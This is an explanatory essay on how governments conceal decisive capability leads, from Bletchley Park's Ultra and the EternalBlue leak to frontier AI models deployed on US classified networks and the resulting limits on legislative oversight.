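# How governments keep decisive capabilities secret, and what that means for the oversight of AI

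## What a secret capability lead is, and who is kept from knowing

A capability lead is a technical ability that one state or company has before its rivals do. Governments have held such leads in aircraft, satellites and above all codebreaking, and have often hidden them for years while using them. In the best-known case, Britain read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine during the Second World War, and British officials kept this from the public until the 1970s. The capability depended on secrecy, because an enemy who learns that someone is reading its cipher will usually change it.

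Private companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and defence and intelligence agencies now run these models on secret networks. Rules that officials wrote for older secrets limit what legislators, auditors and foreign governments can learn about what the models do there.

### The vocabulary of state secrecy

Signals intelligence is intelligence gathered by intercepting communications and, when they are encrypted, breaking the encryption. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) does this work. Its *Research Overview* lists cryptologic mathematics first among the agency's research areas.

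Classification is the legal marking of information so that only people with both a clearance and a need to know may see it. The United States has three levels (confidential, secret and top secret), ranked by how much harm disclosure would do. A clearance, granted after a background investigation, makes a person eligible to see material up to a given level. To establish need to know, whoever controls the information must separately judge that the person requires it for an official task. A top secret clearance alone therefore doesn't entitle a naval engineer to open a codebreaking file.

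Special access programmes are US programmes that restrict access more tightly than their classification level requires. Their managers keep lists of the people they have admitted, and will not acknowledge that some of the programmes exist. An inspector with the highest clearance can therefore be shut out for not being on the list.

### Four things to hide, and five audiences

A government can hide that a capability exists, how it works, how good it is, and what it is for, and it can disclose some of these while hiding others. The US Air Force flies stealth bombers at public displays but keeps the details of their coatings secret. In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models" on the commercial market. He did not say which ones the NSA already uses, or whether any developer had given it an unreleased system, according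 to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

The performance of government AI gets too little attention. A legislator who knows that the army sorts drone footage with an AI model still cannot judge the practice without knowing the model's error rate. Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that states have strategic reasons to conceal the tasks, data, models and evaluation standards in such work, and that their suppliers have commercial reasons to say little. They screened nearly 80,000 research records, mostly by title and abstract, and identified only 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Their search would not have found classified evaluations, so the count covers only what outsiders can read, and it is unclear how much testing governments do.

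Rivals are the most obvious group kept from knowing, and keeping the secret from them is the usual justification for excluding everyone else. Allies may get the product of a capability without the method. For example, a partner government may receive a warning of an attack without learning that it came from a broken cipher. The public tends to find out last. The legislature approves the money and is supposed to check how officials spend it, but members outside the relevant committees may hear nothing. Need-to-know rules also exclude other parts of the same government, sometimes including officials whose own decisions depend on the secret.

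A secret can be closed to one of these audiences and open to people outside government altogether. On May 1, 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced deals with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named the firms (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) and gave the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". Each firm knew what it had signed. Congress, by Senator Elizabeth Warren's account, did not. Warren (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July that the department had given no details of the contracts' breadth or substance beyond that one phrase. Warren asked for the full text, and whether all eight firms had the same terms. So lawyers at a chip maker could read language that a senator had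 to request by letter. (Some committee leaders may have had a closed briefing; the letter does not rule that out.)

The Intercept, a news site, later gave the public a partial view by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported in September that the site had obtained more than 400 pages of the Pentagon's AI contract paperwork, much of it heavily redacted. One of the contracts covers OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. At that point, the site was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other contractors.

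### Where frontier AI stands in late 2026

Companies lead in AI, and they keep part of that lead private. A developer trains a model, uses it for its own research and engineering (internal deployment), and decides later whether to release it. An undisclosed model is one the developer has neither announced nor released. Other models are publicly known but not yet released. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes an OpenAI system that had reached gold-medal standard at the world's leading mathematics competition by August 2025, when its public release was still months away. People knew that the system existed and roughly how good it was, but they could not use it.

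In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the model too good at finding software flaws. According to *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026), a leak appeared in *Fortune* at the end of March, Anthropic announced the model on April 7, and it then gave access to a chosen group of organisations that run or supply critical infrastructure.

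The government itself can be among those kept from knowing about a secret capability lead. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary federal review of some models before release, but a model that its developer never plans to release may not be reviewed. The America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, wants the review to cover sufficiently capable systems at any stage of development.

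### What the public knows about classified use

The public record goes back to 2024, when Microsoft disclosed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies. It was the first large language model a company had deployed fully cut off from the internet, according to GZERO Media's *Tinker Tailor Soldier AI*. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The prototypes the companies agreed to build, as Biddle found in the contracts, became the basis of the tools now on classified networks.

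For a while those networks depended on Anthropic's Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, has since called it a mistake that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model". The dependence became a problem early in 2026, when Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes". When talks broke down, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors by September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), which was published while the two sides were still in court.

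Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed by the end of February to deploy on the Pentagon's classified network. The eight-company announcement followed in May. It covers Impact Level 6, which handles secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) called a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The announcement included a usage figure of 1.3 million personnel in five months, but that figure is for GenAI.mil, a separate, unclassified platform. The department gave no count for the classified networks.

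The NSA kept using Anthropic's models, although it belongs to the same department. In April, while government lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security, two sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the agency had Mythos Preview. Defense One, citing *The New York Times*, later reported that the NSA was using the model experimentally, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The *Financial Times* also reported offensive operations, and said about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. It is unclear whether those engineers take part in live operations. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and Kosiba, speaking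 on the record, confirmed none of it.

So far, models on classified networks have processed secret material without being trained on it. A model can summarise a surveillance report that an analyst gives it, but its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) do not change. Earlier in 2026 a defence official told *MIT Technology Review* that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of the plan, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, company staff would need clearances, and trials on unclassified data would come first. The main security worry, according to a passage of the original report reproduced in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, is that intelligence could become embedded in the model itself. Officials would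 presumably have to classify such a model, so an auditor without clearance could not test it, even with the developer's full cooperation. No public report shows that the training has begun.

Facilities for classified AI work are at least on their way. In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced an AI cloud inside data centres accredited for the most sensitive intelligence work (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

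### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

President Trump set the current US policy on these matters in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on June 5, 2026. It replaced a memorandum by President Biden and has four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

Under adoption, agencies must make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Under adaptation, they must start with commercial or open-source technology, but if security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable, they may customise it or develop AI internally. This clause permits a government model but does not require one. Under assurance, no company may be able to disable, degrade or materially alter a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Accountability rests with commanders and agency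 heads. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act inconsistently with the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year.

Trump also ordered a plan for high-security AI computing sites and a national security test range, and gave officials 90 days to issue a classified annex. The NSA and its partners must draw up standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels", with publication only "where appropriate". Every report the text specifies goes to White House officials, and none goes to Congress.

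In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials assess the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, and both want Congress involved, for somewhat different reasons. Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, notes that Biden's policy sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while Trump's brings the testing in-house. He thinks Congress should set the limits on surveillance. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change. He worries about the people applying Trump's policy, because accountability through the chain of command works only if they respect institutional checks.

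### What is not known

Outsiders do not know what the classified annex contains, how well any model performs on secret work, or which unreleased models, if any, agencies have. They also cannot tell from the public record whether any government has its own secret frontier model.

Indirect evidence suggests that the US government does not have a secret lead in AI. In an online discussion, *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs* ("USG" is the US government, and "labs" are the AI companies), commenters argue that a frontier model takes huge data centres, scarce specialists and a great deal of money, and that a government could hardly gather all three unnoticed. These are forum opinions, but official statements are consistent with them. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to work on "closing the capability gap" between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national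 security staff. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. Officials hiding a better model might say the same things, so the argument about resources should carry more weight than their statements.

This evidence doesn't rule out that an agency took a company's model and tuned it for breaking into networks, which it could do without building a data centre that anyone would notice. One contributor accepts that this is possible but doubts that it has happened. The reports of Anthropic's engineers at the NSA make it seem more likely. The evidence is also American, and Forrest concedes that "we have little insight" into what other countries have, especially China.

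The lessons of the older cases may not all carry over to AI, where private firms hold the lead. Those cases mostly concern a state that employed the experts, owned the machines and chose who would know. In AI, the American state is, in Nguyen's words, a large customer for something it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". The companies have investors, foreign customers and products to advertise, so they have reasons to talk that a codebreaking agency never had. They can also hide things from the government. When Biden's memorandum came out, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared that corporate and government secrecy would combine, and warned that officials might compel companies to keep their algorithms secret. AI systems are also harder to understand than codebreaking. A codebreaker knows how the cipher was broken, but even an AI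 system's programmers often cannot tell why it produced a given answer. An essay at Just Security, a national security law forum, uses the term "double black box" for a system that its own users cannot see into, inside an institution that outsiders cannot see into.

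## How governments hide a lead while using it

A secret capability is useful only if a government acts on it, but each use gives the other side a clue that it exists. If supply ships keep sinking where no aircraft has spotted them, the enemy will eventually wonder whether its ciphers have been broken. A government that uses the capability freely will therefore probably lose it. For most of the Second World War, British codebreakers and commanders used intelligence from broken ciphers but limited its use to protect the secret.

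### From intercept to commander

Ultra was the British code name for intelligence from the enemy's most important ciphers, especially those that German forces produced with the Enigma machine. Enigma looked like a typewriter in a wooden box. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters, then through three wired wheels, then back by another route to light a lamp showing the enciphered letter. The wheels turned as the operator typed, so the same letter could come out differently each time. To read the message, the receiving operator set up another machine the same way, using a key that changed every day. Choosing three wheels from five, a starting position for each and ten pairs of letters to swap gives about 1.6 × 10^20 possible set-ups.

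Wireless operators at British listening stations wrote down the Morse signals and sent the scrambled text to Bletchley Park, the country estate that housed the Government Code and Cypher School. Harry Hinsley, who worked there and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, recalled in a Cambridge seminar, *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993), that mathematicians made the first breaks by hand, exploiting German operators' mistakes. The German air force's operators were the most careless. But German forces came to use about fifty Enigma keys at once, each changing at midnight, and no manual method could keep up.

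To find Enigma's settings, Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman developed a machine called the Bombe from a Polish prototype. An analyst first guessed a phrase that the message probably contained, such as the heading of a routine weather report. Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself, so the analyst could slide the phrase along the intercepted text and reject any position where a letter lined up with itself. The Bombe then ran through the wheel settings and discarded those that led to a contradiction. Its circuits handled the plugboard swaps at the same time, so it had to search only about a million wheel settings (60 wheel orders times 17,576 starting positions).

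Bletchley broke the army and navy keys only after British forces had captured key lists and similar material, because mathematics alone was not enough. By the middle of the war, the staff often had the highest-priority keys by breakfast and could read the rest of that day's signals as they arrived. Bletchley's staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 at the start of 1944.

Decrypts also needed a safe route to the people who could use them. During the Norwegian campaign of 1940, Bletchley read a great many German signals, but British forces lacked the secure communications and expertise to exploit them, as Hinsley explained in an earlier lecture, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992). The rules that Britain and the United States had settled on by the end of the war appear in *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT* (communications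 intelligence), a document from USCIB, the board that coordinated American codebreaking after the war.

In London and Washington, staff officers received Ultra only if the head of their department thought it absolutely vital to their duties. They attended a special briefing and signed an oath. In the field, Ultra normally stopped at the headquarters of an army, a formation of several divisions. The commander there could read it, along with the chief of staff, their deputies and the senior intelligence and operations officers. Units below that level got orders without the reasons for them. A commander could add names to the list, and at least two American headquarters used this loophole to admit more of their staff.

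Detachments called Special Liaison Units, most of them British, carried the messages over their own cipher links. A study of their work that the NSA later declassified describes the routine at American headquarters. The detachment usually delivered messages four times a day. An intelligence officer signed for each one, worked on it in a guarded tent or van, and then destroyed it or handed it back. About 28 Americans held that post in Europe at some point, and most had been lawyers. Because they were only on loan to the local command, they could more easily enforce the rules on officers who outranked them.

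These precautions slowed the intelligence down. Army headquarters had to use one-time pads, sheets of random key for enciphering by hand, because the enemy in North Africa might have overrun a headquarters and seized a cipher machine. That danger had largely passed by 1944, but the rule stayed in force. A station with a machine could handle at least three times as much traffic.

Britain and the United States shared the work of codebreaking. Under an agreement of June 1943, since released by the U.S. Department of Defense, the Americans took the main responsibility for Japanese army and air force ciphers and the British for German and Italian ones. They shared much less with other allies. French units under American command received no decrypts, though staff sometimes gave them the substance in disguised form. USCIB judged that this did them little harm, because the American officers guiding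 their operations did read Ultra. Chinese officials pressed for a share and got a joint unit that trained Chinese codebreakers, but American codebreaking centres gave it no technical help. The Soviet Union got a warning in 1941 that Germany was about to invade. According to the history, which relies on memory for this point, the warning came from a decrypted Japanese diplomatic cipher, and London and Washington had agreed to pass it on.

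### Acting without giving the source away

American wartime regulations, which the NSA has partly declassified, warned that "momentary tactical advantage is seldom worth the risk of compromising the source". They also conceded that the intelligence had no value unless somebody used it.

The best-known compromise was to send a reconnaissance aircraft before attacking. If Bletchley learned when a convoy would leave Naples for Tripoli and by what route, a patrol aircraft would first fly a course that took it within sight of the ships. Its crew would not know that anyone had already located the convoy. The convoy's lookouts would see the aircraft and report it, giving the Axis staff an explanation for the attack that followed. If bombers had flown straight to the convoy, survivors would have reported that no aircraft had spotted them beforehand.

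USCIB lists this among five methods of disguise. Staff could attribute a fact to another source, such as a prisoner's interrogation or a secret agent, and they could invent the agent's report if none existed. They could act on a lower-grade decrypt that contained the same information, or put a conclusion into a general intelligence summary without showing its source. Operational orders had to make sense even if the enemy captured them, so they could never give the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation.

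Poorly worded paperwork could undo all these precautions. A wartime note in the NSA's files lists four ways in which knowledge of the source was leaking, including poor disguise in the information paragraphs of written orders, careless mentions in intelligence summaries, and loose talk by radio telephone.

The codebreakers could also help officers decide which facts were safe to publish. At the two American army group headquarters, the Ultra rooms kept maps of Allied forces as the Germans believed them to be. If the Germans had already identified a unit, officers could name it in a press release.

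People who aren't told the reasons for an order may not follow it. In HistoryNet's account, the Admiralty used decrypts to route a convoy of fuel tankers south of the Azores, away from a concentration of U-boats. The convoy's commander went north instead, where the weather was better and the escorts could refuel, and met the submarines. Only two tankers reached port. Secrecy may not fully explain his decision, since he had recently worked in the Admiralty section that routed convoys and must have had some idea why it changed their courses.

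Records of the Atlantic campaign indicate how much the source helped. Hinsley reports that U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June 1941. Bletchley then began reading naval Enigma almost as fast as the Germans sent it, the Admiralty steered convoys around the patrols, and the average for the rest of the year fell to 120,000 tons. By one calculation, this saved about 350 ships. When the U-boats returned to the north Atlantic in autumn 1942, they were using an Enigma key that Bletchley could not read, and losses on the convoy routes rose steeply until it broke the key in December. The Admiralty therefore had a fair idea of how much shipping it would lose if the Germans changed their cipher.

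### Why German inquiries cleared Enigma

German officers became suspicious. In June 1941, just after sinking the battleship *Bismarck*, the Royal Navy used decrypts to hunt down the supply ships that Germany had stationed in the Atlantic. The Admiralty left two of them alone to make it less obvious that it knew where the ships were, but British warships came across those two by chance, and Germany lost them as well. The German navy investigated and decided that its cipher was secure. It held more inquiries later in the war and came to the same conclusion.

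The German investigators had some good reasons to trust Enigma. Nobody could have tried all 1.6 × 10^20 set-ups, and the investigators did not imagine a method that made this unnecessary. They knew that the enemy would sometimes capture a machine or a list of keys, but expected the damage to end when the keys changed. Hinsley thought their confidence "almost right", because without the new machinery at Bletchley, captured material would have given only brief access.

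The Germans also had other explanations for their losses, some of which the British supplied as cover, such as a spotter plane that seemed to account for an attack. Others were partly true, since by 1943 the Allies were also finding U-boats with improved radar and by taking bearings on their radio transmissions. In the Mediterranean, the Germans blamed Italian traitors for the loss of supply ships, but most of the shipping intelligence came from an Italian machine cipher that Bletchley had broken in the summer of 1941. According to Hinsley, the Germans replied "Pooh, pooh, we are alright!" when the Italians warned them that the Allies seemed to be reading German ciphers.

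It also mattered that the naval signals staff who judged whether the cipher had failed were the people responsible for it. If they had concluded that Enigma was broken, they would have contradicted their own assurances, and thousands of machines would have had to be replaced in the middle of a war.

It is hard to say how much credit the British precautions deserve. They made innocent explanations easier to believe, but the German investigators were already inclined to believe those explanations. Hinsley thought that any confirmation of the German suspicions would have led to repairs that were "not easy but not impossible".

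Germany also had a secret source, and lost it by mentioning it in messages the British could read. From January to June 1942 the Germans read the cipher of the US military attaché in Cairo, who was reporting to Washington on British plans. New Lines Magazine's *The Espionage That Won and Almost Lost the War at El Alamein* quotes a German radiogram crediting a "particularly reliable source" with the news that a British offensive in Libya could not start before June. The Germans sent it in Enigma, a British operator intercepted it, and Bletchley's codebreakers had deciphered it by six that evening. Messages like this led the British to trace the leak to the attaché's reports, and the Americans changed the cipher. The British enforced a rule on their own side against mentioning a secret source in the intelligence drawn from it.

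### Coventry

The most famous story about Ultra's secrecy is that Winston Churchill let Coventry be bombed to protect it. On the night of November 14, 1940, German bombers wrecked the centre of the city and killed more than 500 people. Frederick Winterbotham, who had organised the Special Liaison Units, gave his version in *The Ultra Secret* in 1974. According to the summary of his account in *Bletchley Park and ULTRA*, decrypts warned the government of the raid, and Churchill forbade any steps to protect the city in case the Germans realised Britain had broken their cipher.

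The story probably isn't true. Bletchley was reading German air force signals that autumn, and Churchill was seeing the results. According to the Churchill journal *Finest Hour* (2011), by October 10 he had seen decrypts about German officers joining the embarkation staffs at Channel ports. In the days before the raid, decrypts revealed a big operation called Moonlight Sonata but didn't identify Coventry as the target. Air intelligence expected an attack on London or the south-east. Churchill set out for the country on the afternoon of the 14th, but turned back because he thought the bombers were coming for London.

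Accounts differ on whether the RAF worked out the target a few hours ahead from the radio beams that guided the bombers. If it did, nobody had to sacrifice a city to protect Enigma, because the British could have attributed their warning to the beams, which the Germans knew they could detect. To counter the raid, the RAF sent up more than a hundred fighter sorties, bombed German airfields and tried to jam the beams, with very little success. Hinsley concluded in the 1992 lecture that there was "no substance" to claims that Ultra was of any value in the Blitz.

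### The silence after 1945

Victory removed the enemy but not the secrecy. Other governments continued to use machine ciphers, and news of what Bletchley had done would have taught them to distrust their equipment. (Boris Hagelin, whose firm made the Italian machine, went on to found Crypto AG, a cipher-machine maker that the CIA later secretly co-owned.)

The secrecy around Colossus hurt the British engineers who worked on it. The German high command enciphered its teleprinter messages with a system more complex than Enigma, which Bletchley called Fish. To attack Fish, the Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers built Colossus, an electronic machine with well over a thousand valves. It read intercepted text from a loop of paper tape at 5,000 characters a second and counted statistical patterns that revealed the wheel settings of the German cipher machine. It began work in early 1944, and Hinsley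 calls it the first operational electronic computer. After the war, officials had most of the ten machines dismantled and ordered Flowers to destroy the drawings, which he burned. The public credit for starting electronic computing went to ENIAC, an American machine that the US Army unveiled in 1946, and the British engineers could not mention Colossus when they looked for money or jobs.

Historians also wrote without knowing about Ultra. As Hinsley points out, their accounts of the war included its effects but credited them to other causes. General Auchinleck had thought that without Ultra, Rommel "would certainly have got through to Cairo", but no military historian could say so for three decades. Staff colleges presumably taught some of these misjudgements.

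The Allies' wartime codebreaking became public knowledge in the 1970s. Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer who had worked with the Poles on Enigma, published his account in 1973, and Winterbotham published his a year later. In *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, Deutsch credits both men with setting off the many disclosures that followed. Britain released photographs of Colossus in 1975 and the first batches of decrypts in 1977, and Hinsley's official history began to appear at the end of the decade. Thousands of people had kept the secret for about thirty years, some of them even from their husbands or wives.

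### When states reveal on purpose

The officials in charge of Bletchley Park never wanted the Germans to know about its codebreaking, but in peacetime a government may want its rival to know about a weapon, because a weapon that nobody has heard of cannot deter anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) compares this problem to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device to destroy the world in retaliation for an attack but does not announce it.

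The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long use the term "clandestine capability" for a capability that exploits a weakness the adversary could repair. A new tank still works after the adversary reads about it, but a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may stop working altogether once the adversary finds the flaw. If a government claims to have such a method, the adversary may think it is bluffing, and proving the claim may give the method away.

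*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that two things decide whether a state should reveal a secret capability. The first is uniqueness, because a state risks less by revealing a capability if it has other ways to do the same job. The second is how readily the adversary can respond. *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (Long, International Security, 2021) goes through the combinations. A state can freely advertise a capability if it has substitutes for it and the adversary would need years to fix the weakness. It should keep a unique and easily countered capability in the deepest secrecy. If the capability is unique but hard to counter, or has substitutes but is easy to counter, the choice depends on estimates, such as how long a repair would take.

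Two American cases from the 1980s show the extremes of concealment and disclosure. According to East German intelligence sources, CANOPY WING was an American programme to disrupt Soviet command and control by electronic means. The Soviet Union could have repaired the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, and Washington gave no hint of the programme. But after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying. This disclosure carried less risk because the United States had other sources, and new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for a Soviet air defence force that disliked change.

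American tracking of Soviet missile submarines offers a test because the circumstances changed over time. In the 1960s, tracking offered a unique source of warning of a major war, the Soviet navy looked able to counter it, and the United States kept it secret. A spy ring around John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, then revealed the capability to Moscow, though not to the American public. The Soviet navy built longer-range missiles and moved its submarines close to home. By the 1980s, the United States had recovered some of its tracking ability and believed that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quieter submarines. Admirals now discussed the capability in open testimony to Congress. One former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to convince the Soviets that the challenge was too great to overcome.

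Long thinks that revealing a secret capability is most useful in peacetime. In a major war, a state uses what it has. In a crisis, a rival can back down, repair the weakness and return two years later. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, are more positive about revealing a capability in a crisis. They suggest it might make sense as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. The disagreement is over whether the state can secure a lasting concession before the other side finds a countermeasure. If it can't, it gives up the secret and only delays its rival.

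The most direct challenge to the article came in *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), where David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised the risk of technological diffusion, which is separate from the risk of countermeasures. Once a government shows that a capability is possible, a rival may stop treating it as a gamble and build its own, and so may countries that were never the intended audience. Revealing a capability can therefore be unsafe even when the target cannot defend against it, because others can copy it. The objection matters most for techniques that are easy to reproduce. Few states could have copied the American submarine force, but a method that consists of code can spread much faster.

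A state can also reveal only part of a capability, as with the stealth bombers at public displays. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends partial disclosure for naval missiles, and Green and Long think American officials combined it with deception by feeding the Soviet Union false details about stealth. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, suggests that officials might even hint at capabilities that do not exist, to make a rival waste money. Outsiders should therefore be careful with official hints about secret technology, which may be meant to mislead.

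Holmes also observes that a weapon kept completely secret may work badly, because its users never practise with it in realistic conditions. Green and Long found that even in classified war games, many players lack access to the relevant programmes, so organisers ask them to take the effects on trust. One American war-gamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". Very few officials see the whole range of secret programmes, and those who do are senior and busy.

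The theory fits its American cases well, but those cases include only capabilities that somebody eventually disclosed. They therefore cannot show how often governments conceal something they would have done better to reveal.

### An illustrative model of use and exposure

Ultra's managers had to decide how heavily to use a source they meant to keep secret, which is a different decision from the one in Green and Long's theory. A simple model illustrates the trade-off, using numbers that do not come from any historical case.

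Let u be the intensity of use, from 0 (never) to 1 (at every opportunity), and let v be the value of a month of full use, so a month at intensity u is worth uv. Let the monthly risk of exposure be h + ku². The background risk, h, comes from spies, defectors or a routine change of cipher, and it applies even if nobody uses the secret. The risk from use is ku². It grows with the square of use because investigators look for patterns, and twice as many odd incidents give them roughly four times as many pairs to compare.

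If the monthly risk is constant, the secret lasts on average 1/(h + ku²) months. The expected total value is therefore

uv / (h + ku²).

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives h = ku², which means that use adds as much risk (ku²) as was already there (h). The best intensity is therefore u = √(h/k), or full use if √(h/k) is above 1. With h = 0.01 and k = 0.04, the best intensity is one half.

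| Intensity of use | Monthly risk of exposure | Expected life | Expected total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25% | 80 months | 20v |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50 months | 25v |
| 1 | 5% | 20 months | 20v |

Using a lead fully yields the same total benefit as using it at a quarter of the rate, but four times as fast. A government that expects to lose the war within two years might reasonably prefer full use.

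In this model, cover lowers k. If reconnaissance flights and similar tricks cut k from 0.04 to 0.01, the best intensity rises from one half to full use, and the expected total doubles to 50v. The flights and invented agents were worthwhile because they let commanders use Ultra more. A higher background risk also favors heavier use, because the secret will not last long anyway. If h rises to 0.04 while k stays at 0.04, full use becomes best, but the expected total falls from 25v to 12.5v.

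The argument for restraint depends on the squared term. If the risk rose only in proportion to use, as h + ku, full use would always give the highest total. The model also treats every month as equally valuable, but some months of a war matter more than others. Commanders would rationally hold back in quiet months and take large risks before something like the Normandy landings. The model also assumes that the advantage ends once the enemy has evidence of it, but the German inquiries show that an enemy can have the evidence and explain it away.

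### Software flaws: keep or report

When an intelligence agency finds a flaw in widely used software that the maker doesn't know about, it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers, or report it so that the maker can repair it. Keeping Enigma's weakness secret mainly endangered Germans, but while an agency keeps a flaw in Windows secret, hospitals, banks and ministries in its own country are open to attack by anyone else who finds it.

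In the United States, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose security flaws or keep them secret. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. The White House published the charter in November 2017. An agency that finds a new flaw notifies a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends what to do. The secretariat tells the other member agencies, and any that disagree have a few days to say so and discuss the case. If they can't agree, a board votes. Its members come from the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, and civilian departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. They weigh how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence or police work, and what would happen to American companies and alliances if the government's knowledge of the flaw came out. If the board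 votes to keep a flaw secret, it must review the decision each year.

Agreements with foreign partners or private suppliers can exempt a flaw from the process, so an agency that buys a hacking tool may have no right to report the flaw it exploits. Outsiders also cannot tell how strongly the process favours disclosure. The government's first public figures, which covered 2023, listed 39 flaws disclosed but did not include the number kept secret.

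EternalBlue is the best-known case of a leaked flaw that a government had kept secret. It was an NSA exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) for the part of Windows that shares files and printers across a network. An attacker could use it to run code on another machine without the user clicking on anything. Former officials told *The Washington Post* in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, that it produced extraordinary intelligence, and that some staff had asked whether it was too dangerous to keep. It is not publicly known whether the flaw ever went before the board.

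A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. The group published EternalBlue in April. On May 12, attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, where it encrypted files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England. Many victims had not installed the March patch. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June, the NotPetya attack, which they attributed to the Russian military, used the same exploit and did billions of dollars of damage.

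By Green and Long's criteria, the NSA was right to conceal EternalBlue, because it was highly productive and Microsoft could repair the underlying flaw within weeks. The criteria leave out what others could do with a stolen copy, which is close to the danger of diffusion that Allison and Herzog raised. The illustrative model has the same gap, which can be corrected by subtracting D, the damage a leak does to the holder's own side, from the total. With the original numbers, a secret's expected yield is at most 25v, so if D is larger than that and a leak is sure to come eventually, the agency should report the flaw at once. This calculation is harder in practice because the agency gains v while hospitals and companies suffer D, which is a reason to have Commerce and Treasury on the board.

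AI systems that find software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, will probably lead agencies to report more flaws rather than keep them secret. If one AI system can find a flaw, a rival's may find it soon afterwards, which raises the background risk h for every flaw an agency keeps. In the mathematical model, raising h from 0.01 to 0.04 halves the best possible yield, so half as much potential damage would justify reporting the flaw.

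## The case for keeping the most advanced AI secret

People who want the most advanced AI kept secret mostly fear that a rival will copy it. The danger to Ultra was different, since Britain would have lost it if Germany had changed its ciphers. They argue that the most advanced AI may decide the balance of power between states. A model is a computer file and the methods behind it are ideas, so a rival can copy both. A rival can learn what is possible and where to look even from a published paper. They conclude that a country with a capability lead should guard it closely, and that the state should do this if companies can't.

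The argument is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of mental work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, which would do it far better.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, endorsed the first step of this argument. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. All 12 members voted for the report. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power" (Martina and Tong, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, 2024).

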